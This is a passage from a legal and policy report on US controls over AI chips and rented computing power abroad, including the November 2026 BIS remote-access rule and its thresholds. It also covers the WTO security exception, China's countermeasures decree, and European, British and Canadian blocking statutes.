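The foreign direct product rule is even older. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) dates it to 1959 and reports that it caused little controversy while it covered mainly military items and satellites. That changed after 2020, when the United States began applying it to ordinary commercial goods.

The allies have reacted very differently this time. Dodge observed in 2023 that China had protested against the chip controls but that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not. Customary law can shift in favor of a claim if the states whose companies bear the burden accept it for long enough. But these four governments may have kept quiet because they share the American aim or did not want a quarrel with Washington. Ruys and Ryngaert suggest that European governments similarly said little about American fines on their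 banks because they largely agreed with the sanctions and treated the fines as the banks' private problem. The silence over chips is therefore only weak evidence that the four governments accept the legal claim.

### Consent, security and evasion

Defenders of the American rules can argue that foreign buyers agreed to them. During the pipeline dispute, Copulos, a Heritage Foundation analyst, argued in *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* that European companies had signed contracts regulating technology transfers and should face prosecution if they broke them. The argument is fairly good for a data center that accepts license conditions to get its chips. Ruys and Ryngaert, who object to reexport controls, also treat an end-use undertaking as a possible exception.

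The argument from consent is much weaker for later owners, because a company that buys used servers from that data center may have promised nothing to anyone. The European Communities had a more basic objection, which applies even to the first buyer. They argued that a private contract cannot give a foreign government the power to regulate, and that a company cannot waive its own state's right to object. If the buyer breaks its promise, the seller can sue for damages, but that does not mean the seller's government can fine the buyer.

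The security argument is stronger now than it was in 1982, because the United States claims that the chip controls protect its national security, a claim it did not make for the pipeline ban. A state that sees a threat to its security has a serious reason to act before the harm occurs. But the European Communities understood the protective principle to cover only acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, which do not include selling computer chips. Without a limit like this, the same argument could cover steel, medicines or university courses, since a rival's army benefits from all of them.

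The third argument is that a purely territorial rule is too easy to evade. If American law stopped at the border, a Chinese buyer could set up a company in Singapore, import the chips and send them on. Rizor (1989), in *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls*, proposes borrowing a "doctrine of evasion" from tax law. Under this doctrine, a state could act against schemes to get around its rules, but its law would otherwise stay territorial.

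This seems the best compromise, although it would give the United States less than it now claims. Ruys and Ryngaert would limit any such ground to artificial arrangements with no real business purpose. That would cover a shell company in Singapore, but not a South Korean company that designs its own chip and sells it to Beijing, because that is ordinary business. The sale may defeat the purpose of the American controls, but it is backfilling rather than evasion, since the company is only selling what the law stops others from selling.

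### China's test, applied to China

In April 2026, China adopted its own criteria for judging foreign measures in State Council Decree 835. According to Reed Smith's summary, officials must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organizations, and any other relevant factors.

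The nexus criterion is close to Dodge's "genuine connection" and Ruys and Ryngaert's "substantial connection". The harm criterion is different because, as Ruys and Ryngaert stress, a measure can harm another country economically and still be lawful. American lawyers weigh other states' interests against those of the regulating state. In *Timberlane*, a case the European Communities cited, an American appeals court balanced factors such as the parties' nationality, the place of the conduct and the relative effects in each country. The Chinese list does not expressly give weight to the foreign state's reasons. It also leaves the decision to a government department, which Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s New Countermeasures Regulation* identifies as the Ministry of Justice, whereas under *Timberlane* judges do the balancing.

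The decree also asserts China's own right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. The suspended rare-earth rules in Announcement No. 61 seem unlikely to pass a strict version of that test. Under those rules, a German company could need Chinese permission to sell a German-made magnet to a French customer because the magnet contains a trace of Chinese rare earths. The clause on Chinese technology passes only if the origin of technology counts as an appropriate connection, but accepting that would undo China's main jurisdictional objection to the American foreign direct product rule, which relies on the same kind of connection.

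China could reply that the United States did it first, and the decree names reciprocity as a source of jurisdiction. International law lets a state respond to a breach with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. That might justify restrictions on American companies, but not control of the German one.

### The WTO security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), one of the main treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. A license requirement with a presumption of denial is likely to breach that rule. But Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to trade that supplies a military establishment or is taken during an "emergency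 in international relations".

The United States maintains that each country alone decides whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit, the panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly related to it, while leaving Russia considerable freedom to define its security interests. Russia won on that basis. In 2022 other panels rejected the exception for American steel and aluminum tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough to justify it. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so those rulings never became binding.

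The military clause seems to fit a chip for a weapons laboratory well but a chip for a Chinese shopping website badly, unless the United States can show that the military would benefit indirectly. China began a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022. An earlier complaint by the European Communities, about an American law on Cuba, could have tested extraterritorial measures, but they suspended it after a political settlement. In 2020 Ruys and Ryngaert still described the issue as largely untested. Renting out computing power is a service, so it comes under a different WTO agreement, which has a similar security exception.

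Even a clear American victory at the WTO would not settle the question of jurisdiction. Article XXI excuses a breach of the GATT, but it does not give a state any authority over foreign companies beyond what customary law allows. South Korea could still object that the United States had no right to regulate the chipmaker's sale.

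## How does the United States control computing power rented abroad?

The United States mostly did not regulate the rental of AI chips in foreign data centers until its new rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about how its rules apply. The opinion concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and BIS confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. A foreign customer could run the software remotely without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

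The export control list had no entry for AI chips in 2009, so the opinion did little to weaken controls on them. After October 2022, it meant a Chinese company could rent the computing power of chips it was forbidden to buy.

Representative Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would close the gap directly. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it among legislation "on the way".

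Meanwhile, BIS used its existing powers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was examining how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. BIS issued the new rule in November. Although BIS is responsible for the EAR, its press release describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS skipped the usual round of public comment before issuing the rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, while the rule is in force.

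### How much Chinese laboratories relied on rented chips

Giant data centers in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026).

Shortly before the rule came out, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia required 51% of its partners' overseas rentals to go to non-Chinese customers. This suggests that Chinese customers were taking about half the capacity, or more, at some of these companies, since Nvidia would otherwise have had little reason to set the quota.

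SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to a summary of its article in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). That suggests a large market, but the total may include projects that have no Chinese customers and are waiting for licenses under another part of the rule.

There were also ways around the controls besides renting. Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China itself. There is good evidence that leading Chinese laboratories used a lot of foreign capacity, but much weaker evidence of how dependent they were on it, because none of these sources gives the share of any laboratory's computing that came from abroad.

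### What the November 2026 rule licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new end-use control, section 744.24, to the EAR. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives a covered customer a significant volume of computing power.

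Suppose a Taiwanese company sells servers with H100 chips to a data center in Japan that plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to an AI company in Beijing. The server maker has to consider five points.

The control covers AI chips in entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it leaves out high-bandwidth memory.

The servers come from Taiwan, so American export controls cover them only if they are subject to the EAR. The rule keeps the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination in the world, replacing the narrower list of destinations in BIS's 2024 table. A German hospital's AI chip is now subject to the EAR if it meets the production test, although the hospital will not normally need a license.

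Sellers cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid these controls either. If a foreign server contains a covered American chip, the seller has to account for the chip, however small its share of the server's value. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers lose the exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. Failing to ask is no defense here either, so the server maker has to find out who will rent the chips. BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

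Customers who rent computing power face the same headquarters test that BIS already applies to buyers of AI chips. The control covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as covering those in countries under an American arms embargo. The Japanese data center is covered because its customer is from Beijing. A Singaporean company with Chinese employees would not trigger the control unless it or its parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

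The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" such a company. It would still apply if a reseller in Singapore rented the chips and passed the capacity on to a company in Beijing. The word "for" also seems to cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese client's behalf.

The computing power has to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. The Beijing company's share is 1,000 H100s, or 15,832,000 TPP, so the server maker needs a license.

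The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case when a Chinese company would rent the chips, but it presumes denial when a company based in Beijing tries to buy them for its own data center in Japan. The more lenient treatment of renting makes some sense, because a data center operator can cut off a customer's access, while a seller cannot easily repossess chips.

### Counting to 12,000,000

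At 15,832 TPP each, the threshold falls between 757 and 758 H100s:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656 TPP

H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice a data center can rent out 94 full servers but not 95.

Newer hardware reaches the limit with far fewer chips. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack in which Nvidia connects 72 chips so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia lists its dense speed at 4 bits as 1,080 quadrillion operations per second, or 1,080,000 trillion:

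1,080,000 × 4 bits = 4,320,000 TPP per rack

2 racks = 8,640,000 TPP

3 racks = 12,960,000 TPP

Two racks are below the threshold and three are above it. The threshold is fixed, so the amount of equipment it allows will keep shrinking as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

The count includes "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Suppose one customer from Beijing rents 400 H100s at a site in Osaka and another 400 at a site in Tokyo:

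400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP at each site

2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP in total

The operator is over the threshold if the sites are linked, but if they are truly separate, each site is at little more than half the threshold.

It is less clear how the threshold applies when several Chinese companies use the same data center. In explaining the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If the threshold applies to each customer, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to all of them together, the second contract would exceed it. A careful operator would add the contracts together, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the aggregation works.

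TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not the total amount of computing it can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. That cluster has about 32.4 million TPP, well over the limit. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. The same work would take about five months on 757 chips. The threshold would have slowed V3's training without preventing it, but the limit is severe for a laboratory competing with today's largest models, because that requires far more computing power.

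### When the tenants change

A data center may receive its chips for one purpose and later use them for another. Suppose the Japanese operator first rents all its H100s to a local bank. The bank leaves a year later, and the Beijing company rents 1,000 of the chips. The chips have not moved, and the original seller did nothing wrong.

The rule covers this case as a "transfer (in-country)", which under the EAR includes a change in an item's use within a foreign country. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a license before the new service starts. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original deal. A company that buys used servers is therefore bound by the same restriction.

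Services that were already running when BIS published the rule have a 90-day grace period. A data center that was supplying more than the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers must have obtained a license, not just applied for one, by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Other departments may take 30 days to review an application, so an operator that waits for the comment period to close in January is likely to miss the deadline. Shipments already on the way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions, which ends on December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

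### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social networks use to choose which products or posts each user sees. BIS explains that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to rank its products, but it would need a licensed data center to train a chatbot on the same chips. The exception spares a large amount of ordinary business but makes the rule harder to check, because it depends on what the customer runs, and a cloud provider often cannot see this. Many providers avoid looking at their customers' data. A contract can forbid other uses, but the chips will run either program, and the customer has a reason to use idle capacity for its AI research.

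### Five countries with a license requirement of their own

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that someone might send the chips on to a forbidden destination. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

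There is no small-quantity exemption comparable to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A Malaysian university that wants eight H100s for its own research is affected, even though it rents out no computing power.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, provided that the seller reports the transaction. The combined effect of the two controls depends on who is building the data center and who will use it:

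| Data center | Customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, in Japan | Local companies | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | A Beijing company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |
| Japanese company, in Malaysia | Local companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company, in Malaysia | Local companies | No, but the seller must report |
| American company, in Malaysia | A Beijing company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |

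The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so the American company gains nothing from it in the last case. For most other customers, the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors in the five countries. The security argument for it is that BIS can fine an American company more easily than a foreign one. But a local employee or contractor can still steal servers from an American-owned site, so ownership is only a rough substitute for knowing how well a site guards its chips.

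BIS also made it harder for chip designers in some countries to have AI chips made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and these designers now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Without this change, a Chinese company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could more easily have tried to order chips of its own design through a third country.

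### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. This matters to operators because a company that broke the old rules could face penalties for past business even if it now gets a license.

The operators have a strong defense. BIS told the public twice that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it kept that position for years after it began controlling AI chips. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 American export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access. Supporters of the new rule have also described the earlier position as a gap in the law, which helps the operators because there would have been less of a gap to close if the rentals were already illegal. In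 the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, says that China had been exploiting "loopholes" for years.

BIS would have a better case against arrangements that were rentals in name only. Suppose a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and reserved the whole data center for as long as the chips would last. BIS could argue that this company was the real recipient of the chips, and sales to such a recipient have needed a license since 2023 under the headquarters test. The advisory opinions would not be much of a defense, because they concerned the supply of computing capacity and not the export of the hardware. This argument would not apply to a normal cloud provider that rented part of its capacity to a Chinese customer by the month.

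### A control on chips or on a service?

BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley reads the rule as considerably narrowing the old position but not entirely overturning it. The license requirement still applies to the chips, which leaves two weak points.

Data centers in the United States are the larger gap. When an American cloud company installs chips in Virginia, nobody exports them, and an in-country transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country. The control therefore does not seem to apply when a Beijing company rents those chips over the internet. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Treating domestic and foreign data centers differently is hard to reconcile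 with BIS's stated concern about what Chinese companies do with the computing power, since the customer gets the same trained model whether the chips are in Virginia or Osaka. One defense is that American authorities can search a data center in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer.

The other weak point is the treatment of existing customers. If a Chinese company was renting 1,000 H100s before the rule and keeps renting them, it is difficult to say what anyone has exported or transferred. That may be why BIS threatens data centers with such customers with restrictions on future exports. An operator that needs new chips every year will take this threat seriously, but it has less force against one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

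The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access itself, which would deal with both problems if BIS used that power fully.

### Splitting capacity

A customer can stay below the threshold by dividing its rentals. If ten unrelated providers each supply 757 H100s from separate data centers, the customer has 7,570 chips and about 120 million TPP, ten times the limit. The linked-data-center test covers this arrangement only if the sites operate as a unified whole.

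Operators have an incentive to separate their sites too. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether to keep capacity for Chinese-headquartered customers separate. This ordinary legal advice shows that operators can respond to the rule by rearranging their networks instead of giving up Chinese customers.

How much a customer gains depends on the work. Chips that train one large model exchange results constantly, so spreading the job over ten unconnected sites would be slow, and connecting the sites well enough to fix this would probably make them count as linked. Running a finished model is much easier to divide because each user's question can go to a different data center. Small experiments are also easy to divide. The rule is therefore a fairly good barrier to large training runs but a poor one to other work. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis similarly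 expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their models overseas.

### Can BIS enforce it?

To detect a violation, BIS has to know how many chips a foreign data center uses for each customer, who owns that customer, whether the customer rents through a reseller and, if the customer claims the recommender exception, what program it is running. The data center's operator usually holds most of these records abroad.

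Controls on physical chips have a discouraging record. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, smugglers moved a very large number of servers into China despite customs declarations, serial numbers and the bulk of the equipment. A rental contract leaves far less for an outsider to find. BIS gained some experience from the customer checks in the January 2026 rule, but those covered only buyers that had applied for licenses and given their details.

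BIS tries to make up for this by pressuring countries and companies. In the rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Companies involved could end up on the Entity List.

Suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that chip sellers are refusing to supply "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, if any of their capacity goes to Chinese companies. The law would let those neoclouds rent out up to 757 H100s without a license and apply for permission to rent out more. Nvidia has reportedly told partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused related loans.

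Sellers have reason to be cautious, because they cannot monitor every tenant and a single customer is worth less to them than their access to Nvidia's chips. For now, their caution probably restricts Chinese companies more than BIS could by itself. It may not last, because sellers with unrented capacity will look for tenants, and they may relax once they see which cases BIS pursues.

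## What do blocking statutes in Europe and elsewhere forbid?

The EU Blocking Statute, the best-known law of this kind, forbids compliance only with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex contains no American chip control, so a European cloud company can turn away a Beijing customer because of the American chip rules without breaking the Statute. Britain and Canada have similar laws but have not used them against the chip rules either.

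### The list of foreign laws

The EU adopted the Statute in 1996, after the United States passed laws penalizing foreign companies for business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) now lists six American statutes and two sets of regulations, all concerning Cuba or Iran. It does not list the Export Control Reform Act or the EAR. Its last update took effect in August 2018, four years before the first chip controls on China.

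One entry does resemble an export control. The Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations, which the US Treasury administers, forbid companies to reexport controlled American goods if they know or have reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. Suppose a German company holds a stock of American-made servers. If it refuses to send them to Tehran because of these regulations, it breaches the Statute unless it has permission. If it refuses to send them to Beijing because of the EAR, it does not. (The EU has its own restrictions on trade with Iran, and the company may always refuse because of those.)

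European companies can therefore sign American end-use undertakings, check where a customer's parent company is headquartered and reject orders that would need an American license. A rejected buyer may still have a claim for breach of contract, as Sensor's customer did in 1982.

The EU could change this quite quickly. The Commission may add to the list any foreign law that applies extraterritorially and harms the interests of the EU and its companies. The European Parliament and the governments in the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by four months. The Commission adopted the 2018 Iran update on June 6, and it took effect on August 7. But each entry refers to the foreign law as it stood when the EU listed it, so an entry for the American chip controls would need revision almost every year.

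The political obstacle to listing the American chip rules is larger. American sanctions on Russia also affect European companies, but the EU has never listed them, probably because it agrees with their purpose. The Dutch government itself blocks exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China. If the EU listed the chip rules, it would forbid companies to follow a policy that one of its members partly shares.

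### Reporting, foreign judgments and damages

The Statute applies to every company incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American companies, and to most people who live there. Under Article 2, a company and its directors and managers must inform the Commission within 30 days of learning that a listed law affects the company's economic or financial interests.

Article 4 bars courts in the EU from recognizing or enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed laws. One of those laws, the American Helms-Burton Act of 1996, lets Americans sue companies that use property the Cuban government took from them. If an American won $10 million in a Florida court from a Spanish hotel company that runs a resort on such land, no court in the EU could enforce the judgment. The American could still collect from any property the company owns in Florida.

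If that happens, Article 6 lets the hotel company sue in Spain to recover the $10 million and its legal costs. A court can order the seizure and sale of the American's assets in the EU, including shares in European companies. This remedy is strong if the claimant has property in Europe but of little use otherwise. It is also hard to use if the damage comes from a government fine, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts.

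### The ban on compliance

Article 5 forbids companies to comply with a listed law, whether through action or deliberate inaction, and whether directly or through a subsidiary or middleman. A German parent therefore can't avoid the ban by telling its subsidiary in Dubai to refuse an Iranian customer's order. Each member state sets its own penalties, and in Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

The ban does not require anyone to start doing business with Iran or Cuba. A company may also leave either country because it is losing money there. As with the Shanghai subsidiary, whether a company's refusal is lawful depends on its reason.

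A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with a listed law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes this permission as an exception for "specific and duly motivated circumstances". Under criteria from 2018, the Commission considers factors such as whether the company is already under American investigation, has American owners or subsidiaries, or could be bankrupted by the losses. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, and the ban on complying still applies while the company waits.

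Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for banks and investors, did get permission. IFIC Holding, an Iranian-owned company whose dividends Clearstream had blocked, challenged that permission in the EU's General Court and lost in 2023. The case shows that permission can leave the sanctioned customer worse off, because it removes the customer's best legal argument. The Statute does not require the Commission to publish its authorizations, so it is hard to know how many other companies have one.

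### Bank Melli and the telephone contract

The most important case on the ban concerned ordinary phone and internet lines that Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, bought from Telekom Deutschland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the bank had always paid on time and needed the lines to do business from its German office.

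The United States reimposed its sanctions on November 5, 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom canceled all the contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other sanctioned companies with links to Iran. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to respect the notice periods, so in December it canceled again with proper notice, giving no reason. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States and was pursuing a merger there worth billions of dollars. The legal scholar Lieberknecht contrasts that merger with a commercially insignificant contract in Hamburg.

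Bank Melli sued, and the German appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to apply Article 5. One issue was whether the ban applied when no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. The Court held that it did, because the listed laws work partly through the mere threat of penalties, and a ban that depended on an American order would miss most of their effect.

Proof was the harder issue. German law normally requires the person who alleges a breach to prove it, but Telekom held the evidence of its own motive, which might be a business secret. The Court therefore divided the burden of proof. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if all the evidence available to the judge suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it was not.

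The Court also limited the remedy. A German court can treat a cancellation that breaches Article 5 as void, which forces the company to keep serving the customer. That restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which EU law protects. The national court must therefore weigh the aims of the Statute against the probability and size of the company's losses. A company that never asked the Commission for permission is in a weaker position, and Telekom had not asked.

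### What German courts did next

The Hamburg appeal court found against Telekom in October 2022 and did not allow a further appeal. It held that Telekom's belief about American law mattered, whether or not that law had prohibited the contract. German commentators have criticized this reasoning because it can punish a company for obeying a rule that did not apply to it. Their reading of the word "comply" is fair, but the opposite approach would reward companies that overcomply, and these American laws work in large part through overcompliance.

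In *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance*, Tehran Bureau reports a similar result from June 2025. A bank had closed the accounts of a German of Iranian descent, a customer for more than three decades, soon after the US Treasury sanctioned him in 2020. The Frankfurt appeal court inferred the bank's motive from the timing and held that he was entitled to compensation.

In March 2025, Germany's highest civil court ruled in another case about assets that Clearstream had frozen. A lower court had declined to enforce the ban while Clearstream's application for authorization was pending. The highest court rejected this approach because it would have let any company suspend the ban by filing an application, and said judges must weigh the interests themselves. But it also accepted that the threat of American sanctions can sometimes justify freezing a customer's property, if resisting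 them would be too much to ask of the company.

These rulings indicate what would happen if the EU listed the American control on rented computing power. Suppose a Frankfurt data center then canceled a Beijing company's contract a week after a warning from its chip supplier. The Beijing company could sue in Germany, and the timing alone might require the data center to prove it had another motive. The data center's best defense would be that it could not survive without new American chips.

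### Britain and Canada

Under Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a minister can make an order identifying a foreign measure that threatens British trading interests, and then direct companies not to comply with it. The Act has no permanent list of foreign laws, so no ban applies until a minister acts. The minister can tailor a direction to particular companies. Disobeying a direction is a criminal offence punishable by a fine.

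The government used these powers in the 1982 pipeline dispute. In June it made an order against the American reexport controls, and in August it directed four companies to ignore them. One was John Brown Engineering, which was building turbines with American parts. The directions gave the companies a legal reason to deliver but did not protect them from the American orders that then cut off their supplies. This is the closest Western precedent for blocking a chip control, because the American measure was an export control and not a financial sanction.

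Another part of the Act responds to American antitrust law, which lets a winning claimant collect three times its losses. Suppose a British company causes a loss of $10 million and an American court orders it to pay $30 million. British courts may not enforce any part of that judgment. If the company has already paid, it can sue in Britain to recover the $20 million that exceeds compensation. Britain has also kept its own version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* since leaving the EU.

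Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, passed in 1984, lets the attorney general forbid companies in Canada from complying with a foreign measure or handing over records to a foreign court. One such order covers the American embargo on Cuba. Later amendments make Helms-Burton judgments unenforceable in Canada and let Canadians recover what they have paid under them. The penalties are harsher than Germany's, with fines of up to C$1.5 million for a company and up to five years in prison for an individual.

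In the best-known case under Canada's blocking statute, Wal-Mart's Canadian stores stopped selling Cuban-made pajamas in 1997 because their American parent feared violating the US embargo. The Canadian government began an investigation, and the stores put the pajamas back on sale within weeks. No prosecution followed. The statute seems to have worked in this case, though Wal-Mart had little to lose by resuming sales, and bad publicity in Canada may have mattered as much as the threat of a fine.

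### What happened to trade with Iran

The EU Statute faced its most serious test after the 2018 update. European governments wanted their companies to stay in Iran because trade was Iran's main benefit from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Most large companies left anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge gas project, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Lieberknecht writes that many other European businesses "quietly backed out" of Iranian contracts.

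EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, much of it because European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. The Statute failed to keep the market open, though it is unclear from these figures how much trade would have survived without it. Germany, France and Britain also created INSTEX, a company meant to handle payments for trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction before closing in 2023.

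The difference in penalties explains most of this. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A German company that obeys American law in breach of the Statute risks a €500,000 fine, and no European authority is known to have imposed even that. Officials also have little incentive to punish a domestic company for protecting itself. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organization that wants the EU to use the Statute more, acknowledges that countries have applied it rarely and in different ways.

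### Signals or leverage?

This record supports the view that blocking statutes are mainly diplomatic signals. A government uses one to register its objection, and companies keep obeying Washington but are careful about what they say. On this view, the statutes may even harm the companies they are meant to protect by adding a second legal risk.

Defenders reply that a blocking statute can change the bargaining between governments. They can point to the Helms-Burton Act, on which the United States and the EU reached an understanding in 1998. For more than two decades, American presidents suspended the right to sue under the Act over Cuban property. But the EU's Statute was at most one of several sources of pressure. President Clinton first suspended the right to sue in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted the Statute, and the EU had also begun a complaint at the World Trade Organization.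 President Trump let the lawsuits begin in 2019, while the Statute was still in force.

An Austrian case from 2007 is better evidence. The bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investment company was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the Statute, the new owner got an American exemption, and the bank restored the accounts. The threat of a penalty gave both the bank and the American government a reason to resolve the conflict. The American government also gave up very little by allowing a few personal accounts in Vienna.

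France got its companies to deliver without a British-style blocking order, so the pipeline dispute supports the defenders less than it first appears to. The governments' willingness to confront the United States seems to have mattered more than the type of law they used.

Blocking statutes have a much clearer effect on litigation. Since *Bank Melli*, customers in Germany have had a realistic chance of winning if a company drops them soon after an American listing. This protection helps only those with an existing contract, a court nearby and the money to sue. It does nothing for an Iranian buyer whose inquiries European companies ignore. Blocking statutes therefore do more than signal opposition, but they are much better at preserving particular contracts than at keeping a whole market open.

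### The stalled reform

The European Commission announced in January 2021 that it would consider amending the Statute, and consulted the public for eight weeks that autumn. Its *Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation* (2021), published in December, reports that respondents broadly agreed that the EU needed such a law, but complained that few companies and courts knew about the Statute and that it was hard to establish whom to sue for damages. The Commission's guide to the Statute mentions no later step toward an amendment.

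Reformers have suggested a deadline for decisions on authorization, common penalties and enforcement by the EU itself. Their most ambitious proposal is a European fund to compensate companies that suffer American penalties for obeying the Statute. This would address the weakness that drove Total out of Iran, but it would be expensive, since one fine as large as BNP Paribas's could empty the fund. Since December 2023 the EU has also had the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to influence EU decisions. This form of retaliation does not require companies to defy American law.

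Since 2025 the debate has centered on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes in The Hague. After the United States sanctioned four of its judges, Slovenia asked the EU to use the Statute, according to JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions*. The European Parliament called for the same in July and September 2025, and Middle East Eye reports that Spain did so in May 2026.

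On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks, insurers and technology companies may stop serving the court for fear of American penalties. Listing the sanctions under the EU blocking statute would forbid them to stop for that reason. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) also wants the Commission to act before a temporary American license for dealings with the court expires.

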